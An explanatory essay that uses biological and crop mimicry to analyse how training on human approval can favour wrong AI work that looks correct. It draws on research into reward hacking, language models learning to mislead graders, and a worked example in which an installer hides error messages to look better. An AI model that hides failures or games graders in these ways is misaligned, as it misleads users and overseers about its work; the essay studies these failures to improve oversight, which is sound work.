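# Unintended mimicry: when AI systems trained on human approval produce errors that look like correct work

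## Mimicry in nature and training on human approval

In biology, mimicry is an evolved resemblance between one organism and another. It usually persists because a third organism, such as a predator, decides what to eat by appearance. Something similar may happen in AI systems, because developers train many of them to produce work that people approve of, and this training can unintentionally favour wrong work that looks right.

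*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, includes an example in which the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, was asked for a function that opens files inside the folder "/safedir" and refuses all others. ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". Someone in a hurry would test one file inside the folder and one somewhere quite different, see the program open the first and refuse the second, and approve the code. But the program also opens files in a neighbouring folder named "/safedir-private", because their paths start with the same characters, and an intruder would try such a path.

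For a hurried person, this program is a convincing error, meaning a wrong output that the grader (whoever checks the work) accepts as correct. Careless programmers make the same mistake, so one example can't show whether training caused it. The open questions are when training on approval produces such errors, rather than just failing to remove them, and what evidence a grader could ask for to expose them.

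### The wasp, the hoverfly and the bird

Many hoverflies have the yellow and black bands of a wasp but no sting, and a bird that has learned to avoid wasps may avoid these flies too. The wasp is the original, the thing resembled. The hoverfly is the mimic, which looks like the original but lacks its decisive property. The bird is the receiver, which judges by appearance and acts on that judgement. (Biologists call the original the "model", which means something else in AI.) The hoverfly does nothing to create the likeness. It arose because birds ate more of the flies that looked less like wasps, and the survivors passed on their looks.

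With AI work, the correct program is the original, the wrong program that resembles it is the mimic, and the grader is the receiver.

How closely a mimic must resemble its model depends on who is looking. *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, a study of imperfect mimics, notes that older theory treated perfect resemblance as best for the mimic, whereas in more recent theory it need only be good enough to fool the receiver. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, tested this with a series of plastic insects that changed in steps from fly to wasp. They fixed the insects to the lids of small dishes and let wild great tits forage among them. At first they used only flies and wasps, and put mealworms only in the dishes with flies. The birds showed no preference on the first day, but after three weeks 88% of their early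 choices were flies. The researchers then added the in-between forms, all with mealworms. Within about ten days the birds could distinguish all of these from the true wasp, even those that were three-quarters wasp, although the closer copies still gained more protection.

Mantises were easier to fool than the birds. After bad experiences with the wasp form, they reacted to a half-wasp much as they did to a full one. Crab spiders seemed to do the same, while jumping spiders did so only when the form was at least three-quarters wasp. The samples were small (eight mantises, nine jumping spiders), and the researchers had to train the invertebrates differently from the birds, so the comparison between the two groups is rough. A further trial with young chickens is more useful for thinking about graders. Colour made the chicks hesitate most, followed by size, while pattern and shape had weaker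 effects. A mimic can therefore stay inaccurate in traits the receiver neglects. If graders respond to layout and an assured tone but rarely consider unusual inputs, one would expect wrong answers to improve in layout and tone but keep failing on unusual inputs.

Hoverflies are an example of Batesian mimicry, named after the naturalist Henry Walter Bates, who described it in 1862. It is deceptive because the mimic has no defence, and a predator that heeds the warning loses a meal. In Müllerian mimicry, named after Fritz Müller, several species that do have a defence look alike, so the warning they share is honest. Wasps take part in both. *A hypothesis to explain accuracy of wasp resemblances* describes how stinging species resemble one another and how harmless insects of several orders copy their shared pattern.

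Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020), in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, describe the difference between Müllerian and Batesian mimicry using signalling games, a part of game theory in which a sender knows something that the receiver has to infer from a signal. In both kinds of mimicry, different senders give the same signal and get the same response, but the kinds differ in whose interest the response serves. A predator gains by heeding a Müllerian signal, since one pattern is easier to learn than several, and loses by heeding a Batesian one. It cannot tell from the shared signal alone which kind it is facing. By analogy, correct answers that share a clear layout are Müllerian, and they save the grader effort. A wrong answer in the same layout is Batesian, and it benefits from the grader's trust in the correct ones.

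Two other forms of mimicry are relevant to AI. In crop mimicry, or Vavilovian mimicry, a weed evolves to resemble a crop because people remove the weeds they can recognise. In automimicry, undefended members of a species gain protection by resembling defended members.

### How approval training works

Approval training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts an AI system so that its outputs score higher with human graders or with a program that imitates them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration. People without expertise compared pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour, and the program used their choices to learn to play Atari games and move simulated robots.

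For a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, the procedure has four steps:

1. The language model writes several outputs for the same request.
2. People rate the outputs, or say which they prefer.
3. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings.
4. The language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely.

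The third step exists because the fourth needs far more scores than people, who are slow and expensive, could supply. The process relies on people usually being able to judge an output faster and more easily than they could produce a good one, as McAleese and colleagues note at the start of their paper.

In the fourth step, nobody checks whether an output is correct. Suppose one program for the "/safedir" request is wrong but easy to read, another is right but awkward, and the reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.6. The adjustment then makes programs like the first more common. Mistakes in the second step have the same effect, and they do occur. When McAleese and colleagues trained AI critics to look for errors, the critics found hundreds in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless".

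### Correctness, the rating and the score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three easily confused quantities in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The first is true correctness, written R*, which researchers estimate with a gold label, a verdict from a far more thorough check than the grader can make. The second is the human rating, which a fallible person gives in limited time. The third is the score that training optimizes, which normally comes from the reward model.

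Wen and colleagues' programming experiment measured how closely the training reward and actual correctness each matched human judgment. The coding problems had an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct if it passed them all. In a pilot study, human graders wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for code, so they imitated the graders by giving a program the full reward if it passed the two easiest tests. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, this rule correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one human correlated with another (0.63). Correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. The two-test rule therefore predicted human approval better than correctness did, even though a program could earn the full reward while failing every harder test.

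Problems can arise when a system's score differs from the human rating of its work, or when the human rating differs from whether the work is correct. Wen and colleagues cite an example of the first problem, a summarising system whose developers rewarded it for overlap with reference summaries and which learned to write barely readable summaries. Its score was high, but any reader could see the fault. With the second problem, the person rating the work does not see the fault. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early example, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

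Because a reward model learns from human ratings, it can inherit the raters' blind spots, and an output that exploits the reward model may also persuade people. During training the system receives only the reward model's score, so it learns to persuade people only if the faults it exploits are ones that later graders share. Researchers can measure this effect with the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that graders accept. Wen and colleagues found that this rate rose after training.

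### Why pressing on a measure can part it from its target

Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it their target. Suppose an output's score is *s* = *v* + *e*, where *v* is its true quality and *e* is the grader's error. Choosing the outputs with the highest *s* then selects for high *e* as well as high *v*. If *v* and *e* are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, on average only half of the gain in score comes from better quality, and the rest is error.

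So far the measure has only overstated quality, but the error gets worse when one part is easier to raise than the other. A system that cannot solve a problem can still make its answer more fluent, and then every further gain in *s* comes from *e*. If the change that raises *e* also lowers *v*, as when an answer drops a true but awkward qualification, the score rises while quality falls. But where the easiest way to look right is to be right, approval training should make work more correct, which is presumably why it is useful at all.

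Eicher (2026) studied the same problem by simulation in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each artificial "model" in a population has a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value. The parameter ρ sets how strongly the two are correlated. Models with better test scores are copied more often, and true value has no effect on copying. In the simplest version, the final test score hardly depended on ρ, staying between about 0.39 and 0.43, but the final true value rose from roughly zero when ρ was 0 to about 0.40 when ρ was 1. The test scores alone therefore could not show which populations had high true value.

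At the start, beliefs with a good score and a harmful value make up a share of ¼ − arcsin(ρ)/2π. In runs where ρ was 0, that share rose from 25% to about 35% by the end. The simulation contains no real language model, and its results follow from the relation Eicher built into it, so it can illustrate the mechanism but not show how large the effect is in practice. The results also qualify the usual account of Goodhart's law. Stronger selection brought the populations to their final state sooner but barely changed their final true value, which depended far more on the quality of the test.

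### What "unintended" means

Unintended mimicry is a resemblance to correct work that nobody sought. The developers wanted correct work, and the system need not represent what the grader believes. Wen and colleagues use "unintended" to describe only the developers' aims, to distinguish their experiment from others in which researchers told a system to mislead people or trained it to write flawed code. Determining whether the system itself aims to deceive requires separate evidence.

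Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. The lowest level is passive deception, such as that of a stick insect, whose body fools predators without the insect being able to stop it. The paper puts an image generator at this level too, if its training consisted of making pictures that a second program could not tell from real ones. An opossum that plays dead is one level higher because it reacts to a threat, though by instinct. A poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will then believe is at the highest level, strategic deception. The paper defines this as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity" to bring about some outcome.

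Convincing errors can arise at the lower levels, without a plan. The levels are hard to tell apart from outside, so Smith and colleagues suggest changing the circumstances and watching what happens. For example, a dog might whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, in order to play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly does not believe it, the whining is more likely to be a habit. They are similarly cautious about an AI system that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. They would guess that this was a reflex rather than a plan, but they say that only further investigation could tell.

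Some researchers use the word "deception" more broadly. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) applies it to systems that systematically cause false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth, which includes a language model that repeats popular misconceptions from the text it learned to imitate. Convincing errors would probably count as deception under that definition, but often not under the narrower one. The choice of word matters mainly because it can affect how people check for errors. A search for deceptive intent may find nothing behind an error that arose at the stick insect's level, but a good enough check of the work itself can catch the error whatever its cause.

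### Other receivers, and the limits of the comparison

The receiver in training can also be an automatic test, as under the two-test rule, or another AI system in place of a human judge. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) point to a growing body of work that uses simulated users to optimise language models. Each receiver misses different errors. Taylor and colleagues conclude that when several predators hunt the same mimic, selection depends on the mixture of what they can tell apart. By the same reasoning, a system that must satisfy both a test suite and a hurried reader is under pressure to produce work that passes the tests and reads well, and any error that neither would detect can survive.

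That last step is inference, as is much else in the comparison, because little research connects mimicry theory to AI. Eicher names mimicry as a long-term danger and models selection on test scores, and Smith and colleagues use the stick insect to sort kinds of deception. Neither tests whether findings about predators also hold for people who grade AI output. Feedback is one reason to expect differences. The great tits learned to spot near-perfect copies because they found out whether they had chosen well each time they lifted a lid. Someone who approves the "/safedir" program may not learn of its flaw until an intruder has found it.

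## How weeding made weeds look like crops, and what carries over to AI training

Farmers who weed a rice paddy get slower feedback than a bird that lifts the lid of a dish. If they spare a weed because it looks like rice, they may not notice until it flowers, after it has competed with the crop for weeks. In this respect, crop mimicry resembles approval training more than hoverflies' mimicry of wasps does. Farmers did not want weeds that look like rice, just as developers do not want errors that look like correct work.

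### Barnyard grass in the rice paddies

Barnyard grass (*Echinochloa crus-galli*) is one of the worst weeds of rice. Competition with barnyard grasses can cut rice yields by up to 50–70%, according to *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2022). Farmers in Asia have traditionally planted and weeded their paddies by hand, pulling any weed that stands out. Hundreds of generations of this weeding favoured strains that closely resemble rice, the biologist Kenneth Olsen explains in *Hiding in plain sight* (Washington University in St. Louis).

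On dry farmland, barnyard grass sprawls. Its stems bend at the joints and are red or purple at the base, and its leaves are loose. The form that grows in paddies is upright and compact, with straight stems and a green base, and it looks most like rice when it is a seedling. Much of the likeness comes from the angle of the tillers, the side shoots that grow from the base of a grass. In the paddy form they lean outwards much less, so the plant has the outline of young rice.

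The Russian plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov proposed in the early twentieth century that farming could produce such resemblances, but biologists long lacked the evidence to settle the matter. A team led from Zhejiang University, which included Olsen, looked for that evidence in the weed's genome. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, an account by one of the team, describes how they grew more than 800 samples in an experimental paddy in 2017, each in three places, and about 250 of them again in 2018. A plant's shape depends partly on where it grows, so differences that remain when the plants share a field are probably genetic.

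Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) summarises the genetic comparison, which used 328 samples from the Yangtze basin. The team sorted them into mimetic, non-mimetic and mixed groups. If people had kept removing the plants that looked least like rice, the survivors should descend from a small part of the old population and have less genetic variety. The mimetic plants did have less variety, and their genomes showed signs of such a bottleneck. They split from the non-mimetic population about 1,000 years ago. In the mimetic plants, the stretches of the genome that selection seemed to have changed contained 87 genes with a probable role in plant shape, including LAZY1, a key gene for tiller angle.

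The 87 genes are only candidates. Selection on one gene tends to carry neighbouring genes along with it, so far fewer may affect the likeness. The team planned to cross mimetic with ordinary plants to find out which do. The link to weeding is also indirect. The date falls in the Song dynasty, when the population was growing quickly, China's economic centre was moving to the Yangtze, and a fast-ripening rice from Southeast Asia made two harvests a year possible. Farmers may have weeded more thoroughly as a result, but that is a guess based on this history. Upright growth might also help a weed reach the light in a dense stand of rice, even without weeding, though a green stem base is harder to explain that way.

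Two further observations support weeding as the cause. Ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed in the United States, but the rice mimic has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the country's main rice region. Olsen suspects this is because American growers rely on machines, so nobody is selecting weeds by eye. *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems* (2024), a thesis on recognising weeds with cameras, describes an experiment in which annual ryegrass evolved a more wheat-like shape after two generations of selection for wheat-like plants.

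The heritability in that experiment, written *h*², was 0.43. Breeders use this number to predict the response to selection:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, and *R* is how far their offspring exceed it. If the parents scored 10 points above average on some scale of likeness to wheat, we would expect the offspring to score 4.3 points above it. Because the experiment selected for likeness on purpose, it shows that the weed had the necessary variation, but not how fast ordinary weeding would work.

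### When the receiver is a machine

Farmers also separate crop from weed after the harvest by winnowing, in which they throw or blow the seeds through the air so that heavier and lighter ones land in different places. False flax, a weed of flax fields, evolved seeds that travel about as far as flax seeds, so farmers sowed both together the next year. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* lists other ways it resembles flax, including its appearance and the time it takes to mature. Flax dodder, a parasitic climber, got through winnowing while resembling flax much less. Its seeds are normally small, but a mutant form with double seeds became common because the double seeds were large enough to stay with the flax.

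In *Vavilovian Mimicry*, McElroy says the receiver can be a human, an animal or a machine, and proposes including herbicides too. A weed that has evolved resistance would then count as a mimic because the herbicide affects it no more than it affects the crop. This stretches the word "mimic", since such a weed may look nothing like the crop.

A newer receiver is the camera that uses a trained image classifier to identify weeds. GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection* warns that weeds could evolve to get past it. The ryegrass experiment makes that plausible, though it did not test cameras on working farms. This is the receiver in agriculture most like a reward model, since both are programs that learn from examples and then judge in place of a person.

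### The conditions for mimicry, and their counterparts in training

The agricultural cases have four conditions in common, and approval training can meet all of them.

| Condition | In the paddy | In approval training |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Some weed seedlings are greener or more upright than others | The language model writes different answers to the same request |
| A receiver with a partial view | Farmers see shape and colour | Graders see layout, tone and the results of a few tests |
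| Removal of what the receiver recognises | Farmers pull up obvious weeds | Answers with visible faults score low and become rarer |
| Retention of the rest | Spared weeds set seed | Answers with unnoticed faults score high and stay common |

These conditions can raise the false acceptance rate even if no single error becomes more convincing. Suppose that of 100 answers, 60 are right, 30 are plainly wrong and 10 are convincing errors. Graders accept only the 10 convincing errors out of the 40 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 25%. If training then eliminates the plainly wrong answers and leaves the other two kinds in the same proportion, the share of right answers rises from 60% to 86%. But the false acceptance rate rises to 100%, because every remaining error is convincing. On a request that the language model cannot solve, the same process would leave only convincing errors.

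In this example training merely fails to remove the convincing errors. It actively favours them when they score higher than correct work. In a common version of approval training, developers penalise the language model for straying far from its starting behaviour. If the training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer is then proportional to

old probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Take the wrong "/safedir" program that scored 0.9 and the right one that scored 0.6. If β is 0.1, the difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the wrong program by e³, or about 20. If the right program was four times as common before training, the wrong one is five times as common afterwards. With equal scores, the odds would not have changed.

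The formula also shows why variation matters. An answer that had no chance of appearing before training still has none afterwards, whatever its score. If the language model never writes a correct program for some request, approval alone cannot make correct programs common.

### Rye, and when looking right requires being right

Rye began as a weed in fields of wheat and barley, and farmers fought it. McElroy recounts Vavilov's reports of Afghan farmers who swept the ears of rye out of their fields with brooms. Others waited until the rye grew taller than the wheat, then mowed off its ears, and were exempt from taxes for doing so. One Turkish name for rye means that it torments the wheat and barley.

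Farming changed rye at several stages. Seedlings that resembled wheat escaped weeding. Wild rye lives for several years, but ploughing after the harvest killed most plants before they had set seed, so the next generation came from the few that seeded in their first year. At harvest, people carried home only the grain still on the stalk, which favoured plants whose ears held together. Larger grains also had an advantage. Rye became an annual plant with large grains that stay on the ear, which are the traits of a cereal crop. When farmers took wheat and barley to places with colder winters and poorer soil, rye outgrew them, and people began to grow it as a crop. Oats followed a similar path.

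A green stem base does not help feed a farmer, but large grains that stay on the ear until harvest are much of what a farmer wants. When farmers select plants for traits like these grains, a plant can best pass as a crop by becoming useful. Weeding by eye turned barnyard grass into a rice mimic, but people also grew the species for grain. Wu and colleagues note that people domesticated a form of it as a millet about 5,000 years ago, and that this form grows mainly in cool, dry parts of East Asia where rice does poorly.

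For the "/safedir" program, judging the layout is like checking the colour of the stem. Running the program is closer to harvesting, because the user wants the program's behaviour. But two easy tests aren't enough, since the faulty program passes both. If the tests also include neighbouring folders, shortcuts to other places and paths that lead back out of the folder, the simplest program that passes them all probably handles paths correctly.

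Rye also shows the limits of such a check. It became a good crop, but its flour doesn't bake like wheat flour, and harvesting did not select for that. Likewise, a program that passes thorough tests can be slow or hard for others to maintain if nobody tests for those things.

### One source for right and wrong answers

Rice and barnyard grass are separate species, while an AI system's right and wrong answers come from the same language model. Automimicry, in which the mimic and the original belong to the same species, is a closer analogy.

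Mattila, Jiggins and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary and ecological processes influencing chemical defense variation*, measured two toxins that the butterfly *Heliconius erato* produces. These butterflies share a warning pattern within any one region, but toxin levels varied widely among 92 wild ones from three sites in Panama and were skewed towards zero. Rainfall and the caterpillars' diet explained little of this variation. Families reared under the same conditions also differed, so some of it is probably inherited. The study found the variation that automimicry needs, but it included no predators, so it doesn't show that weakly defended butterflies gain protection.

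A weakly defended butterfly inherits the warning pattern of its species, so it does not have to evolve one. Similarly, a language model that has learned to write clearly and confidently will probably write its wrong answers that way too. A polished wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that training favoured polished errors in particular. Unlike a farmer, who can buy cleaner seed, a reader cannot avoid the errors by choosing a trustworthy source, because the same system produces both the correct answers and the wrong ones.

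Mattila and colleagues mention that automimicry could arise because making toxins takes resources, so a butterfly that makes less has more left for other things. Training that penalises length might similarly lead a language model to skimp when the right answer needs a long calculation. Without some such limit on effort, this part of the comparison doesn't apply to language models.

The comparison is also imperfect because each butterfly has its own level of toxin, while the same language model may be right about one request and wrong about the next. A bird that eats a harmless butterfly removes it without changing the others, but a low score for a wrong answer changes the model that will write all the later answers, including the right ones.

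### Natural selection, selective breeding and gradient updates

That change is called a gradient update. A language model's behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. For each scored answer, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of that answer, then shifts them all to make high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike the evolution of weeds, this process requires no death, reproduction or random mutation. A shift based on one answer also affects answers to other requests, so a confident manner that won approval in essays may appear in medical advice. Weeding and gradient updates both make the variants that pass more common, but they can differ greatly in speed and in what else they change.

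People disagree about whether AI training is more like natural selection or selective breeding. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare it to natural selection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception, and by the same logic an AI system may not end up with the aims that its training rewarded. One reply is that training is more like selective breeding, because developers choose the texts, tasks and reward, as breeders choose an animal's surroundings and mate. Dogs are an encouraging example, because breeding gave them calmer stress responses than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

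According to the same reply, gradient updates should work better than breeding because they adjust every parameter in response to each example, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. Language models can also represent ideas as complicated as what people want from a companion, while a dog's genome can't.

AI training is more like breeding in that people set the criterion, but setting the criterion does not prevent mimicry. Farmers on the Yangtze decided which plants lived, and they still bred a weed that looked like rice because they judged by looks. Biologists have argued over whether to call this artificial selection. Delbert Wiens held that weeds that became crops are not true mimics, because artificial selection produced them. Georges Pasteur answered that farmers never wanted weeds that were harder to find, so the selection was involuntary and no different from natural selection.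 Approval training involves deliberate selection, but it also involves involuntary selection where graders cannot see what they are choosing.

Efficient gradient updates can increase an error that graders reward as quickly as they remove a fault that graders notice. A language model may represent what its developers wanted and still receive a higher score for something else. Supporters of the breeding comparison accept a version of this point. They blame the training objective for systems that confirm a troubled user's delusions, because training rewarded those systems for being enjoyable to talk to.

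### Graders who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what approval training does when graders have a partial view. Let *s* stand for everything that happened while the system worked, and let *G*(*s*) be its true value to the grader. The grader sees only an observation *O*(*s*), such as a log file, and forms a belief *B* about what may have happened. The value that the grader assigns is the average over those possibilities:

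*G*obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s*′)

The sum runs over every possible course of events *s*′. From enough comparisons, a reward model learns *G*obs, and training then maximises its average, *J*obs, instead of the average true value, *J*. The overestimation error is the amount by which *G*obs exceeds *G*, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which *G* exceeds *G*obs, or again zero. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, both relative to the behaviour that is truly best:

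- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error is higher, and the behaviour looks better to the grader.
- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower, but the true value is lower too.

"Deceptive" here implies no intention. Assuming that the same events always produce the same observation, Lang and colleagues proved that when no behaviour both looks best and is truly best, the best-looking one must show at least one of these failures. *J*obs minus *J* always equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises *J*obs and lowers *J*, so this difference increases, which means that overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both.

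One of their examples is a system that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time and the grader reads only the log. Success is worth 10 and appears in the log. A failure is worth −6 if the error message is visible and −8 if it is hidden, since a hidden failure leaves the user unaware that anything needs fixing. Not trying is worth 0. The log is empty both after a hidden failure and when the system has not tried. A grader who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the empty log at 0.25 × (−8) = −2.

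| Behaviour | Average true value | Average value to the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Do not try | 0 | −2 |
| Install with errors visible | 2 | 2 |
| Install with errors hidden | 1 | 4 |

Training on the grader's judgement therefore favours hidden errors. In this case of deceptive inflation, the true value falls from 2 to 1 while the apparent value rises from 2 to 4, and the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 3. To prevent this, the grader would have to believe that an empty log has more than a 75% chance of meaning a hidden failure. When Lang and colleagues tested their own version with a simulated grader, the system switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

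More suspicion can cause the other failure. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a suspicious grader takes the silence to mean that the system skipped the job. Training then favours a long, detailed log that the grader would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In terms of mimicry, the grader mistakes an original for a mimic, so the system has to add the log to distinguish its success from a skipped job. Farmers face the same trade-off when they decide whether to pull up a doubtful seedling that may be rice.

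The theory assumes that graders do not know exactly how the system behaves. If they did, and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average. For example, graders who knew that a system always hid its errors would take an empty log as a sign of failure. The theory is also about missing information, while someone who approves the "/safedir" program has all of its code and lacks only the time or skill to see the flaw. The program's behaviour on untested inputs could count as the missing information, but people miss it for different reasons.

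### Correcting for what graders believe

If developers knew what graders believe when they see each log, they could in principle take those beliefs into account in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases with a simulated grader. It found the best behaviour in three cases, though they attribute one of those successes to luck, while ordinary training found it in none.

The method can fail even when the grader's beliefs are known, because some feedback is still ambiguous. In the installation example, a success produces the same log whether or not the system was suppressing errors, so the ratings show only a blend of the values of those two outcomes. A reward function that greatly overvalued success with suppression could fit all the ratings and still encourage the system to hide failures. Lang and colleagues proved that when no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about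 the grader's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about what the grader values.

Developers also can't realistically specify what a grader believes about every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. If developers know that a grader mistook a hand in front of the ball for one holding it, they can attribute the grader's approval to holding the ball rather than to what the hand actually did.

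In their formal account, the true value of a behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the grader cares about it. The rating is the same sum, calculated from how much of each feature the grader believes is present. Developers can work backwards from ratings to true values if these beliefs vary enough. Suppose graders always believe a program is as fast as it is safe. Developers can then learn from the ratings only what safety and speed are worth together. To separate the two, they would need ratings of programs that graders believe are safe but slow.

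Nobody has a full list of the features that people think in, but Lang and Forré also show that an exact description is unnecessary. A broader description will do if it can express every set of values and ratings that the true one allows, and if the ratings then leave no ambiguity. They suggest building this description from a large general-purpose AI model. The work is theoretical, and the suggestion is preliminary. The approach would also require reliable representations of what happened and of what the grader thought had happened, and the first is hard to get for the work that most needs checking. Lang and colleagues also mention the simpler option of combining many cheap ratings based on partial information with some expensive ratings based on full information.

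### Questions to ask of a training process

Someone who wants to know what a training process selects for could begin with these questions:

1. Does the system ever produce correct work on this kind of task, so that training has something to favour?
2. What does the grader, test or reward model see when it gives a score, and what does it miss?
3. Which wrong outputs lose score, and do any score higher than correct work?
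4. Is it easier to earn the score by being right or by some other route?
5. What does the grader conclude from silence, such as an empty log or a missing warning?
6. If a grader accepts an error, will anyone find out, and will that change later scores?

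## Working out when a careful grader will accept wrong work

Graders can accept wrong work because they are hurried or see only part of it. But even a grader without those limits, who knows how often the work is wrong, how much harm each kind of mistake does and how right and wrong work tend to look, will still accept some errors, and sometimes most of them. We can work out when this happens using signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling apart two things that sometimes look the same. Biologists have applied it to mimicry at least since Smyth, Pearce and Oaten's *Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory* (1975).

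### The threshold for accepting

Suppose a grader sums up how good each piece of work looks in a single number, *x*. For a program, *x* might combine the clarity of the code with the results of a few tests. Right work usually has a higher *x* than wrong work, but the two ranges overlap. Three other quantities matter:

- *q* is the share of the work that is wrong.
- *c* is the loss from accepting a wrong item instead of rejecting it.
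- *b* is the loss from rejecting a right item instead of accepting it.

If the grader accepts an item, the expected loss is *c* times the chance that the item is wrong. If the grader rejects it, the expected loss is *b* times the chance that it is right. So the grader should accept when

*P*(right | *x*) × *b* ≥ *P*(wrong | *x*) × *c*

where *P*(right | *x*) is the probability that an item with appearance *x* is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is right equal the odds before anyone looked at it, (1 − *q*)/*q*, multiplied by how many times as likely that appearance is from right work as from wrong work. Writing *L*(*x*) for this last ratio, the rule becomes:

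accept if *L*(*x*) ≥ *qc* / ((1 − *q*)*b*)

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, use a more general version with a separate payoff for each of the four outcomes (right or wrong, accepted or rejected). Only the differences *b* and *c* affect the best threshold.

To get numbers, assume that the appearance of each kind of work follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average for wrong work is 0 and the average for right work is *d*′, so *d*′ is the separation between them. Then *L*(*x*) is exp(*d*′*x* − *d*′²/2), and taking logarithms gives the threshold:

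*x** = *d*′/2 + ln(*qc* / ((1 − *q*)*b*)) / *d*′

The midpoint between the two averages is *d*′/2. The rest of the formula lowers the threshold below this midpoint when *qc* is less than (1 − *q*)*b* and raises it above the midpoint when *qc* is greater.

In the starting case, the separation is 2, 10% of the work is wrong, and the grader's two kinds of mistake are equally bad. The logarithm of 1/9 is about −2.20, and half of that is −1.10, so the threshold is 1 − 1.10 = −0.10. The average error looks slightly better than this, so a little over half of all errors pass. The table compares this case with four others.

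| Case | *d*′ | *q* | *c*/*b* | Threshold | Right work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 10% | 1 | −0.10 | 98.2% | 53.9% | 5.8% |
| Errors are common | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Accepting an error is costly | 2 | 10% | 10 | 1.05 | 82.8% | 14.6% | 1.9% |
| Rejecting right work is costly | 2 | 10% | 0.1 | −1.25 | 99.9% | 89.4% | 9.0% |
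| Errors look more like right work | 1 | 10% | 1 | −1.70 | 99.7% | 95.5% | 9.6% |

The formula assumes that right and wrong work vary by the same amount. If wrong work varies much more, an unusually impressive item may be more likely to be wrong than an ordinary one, and a single threshold is no longer the best rule. The formula also treats each item as a separate decision. If rejected work comes back in a new version, *b* depends on how long the next round takes and how good the new version is likely to be.

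### Why rare errors pass most easily

In the starting case, a batch of 1,000 items contains 900 right ones and 100 wrong ones. A grader who sets the threshold at the midpoint accepts 16 errors and rejects 143 right items, making 159 mistakes. With the threshold at −0.10, the grader accepts 54 errors and rejects 16 right items, making 70 mistakes. The more lenient threshold accepts 38 more errors but also 127 more right items. When errors are rare, most work that looks doubtful is right, so a rational grader gives it the benefit of the doubt.

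Lynn (2005), in *Learning to avoid aposematic prey*, used the same reasoning to explain a puzzle about birds learning which insects taste bad. Eating an insect is like accepting a piece of work, and the bad-tasting insects are like wrong work. In three experiments with artificial prey, birds attacked more of the bad-tasting items when these were common than when they were rare. Earlier theories of learning had predicted that a bird would eat a fixed number of bad-tasting prey, perhaps ten, before learning to avoid them, or fewer when such prey was common.

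In Lynn's model, with a separation of 2 and equal payoffs, a bird eats 33% of the bad-tasting prey it meets when a quarter of all prey tastes bad, and 6% when three-quarters does. The number of bad-tasting prey it eats depends on this rate and on how many there are, so that number first rises and then falls as they become more common. Lynn proposed this explanation after the experiments, and their results are mainly relevant to the rise.

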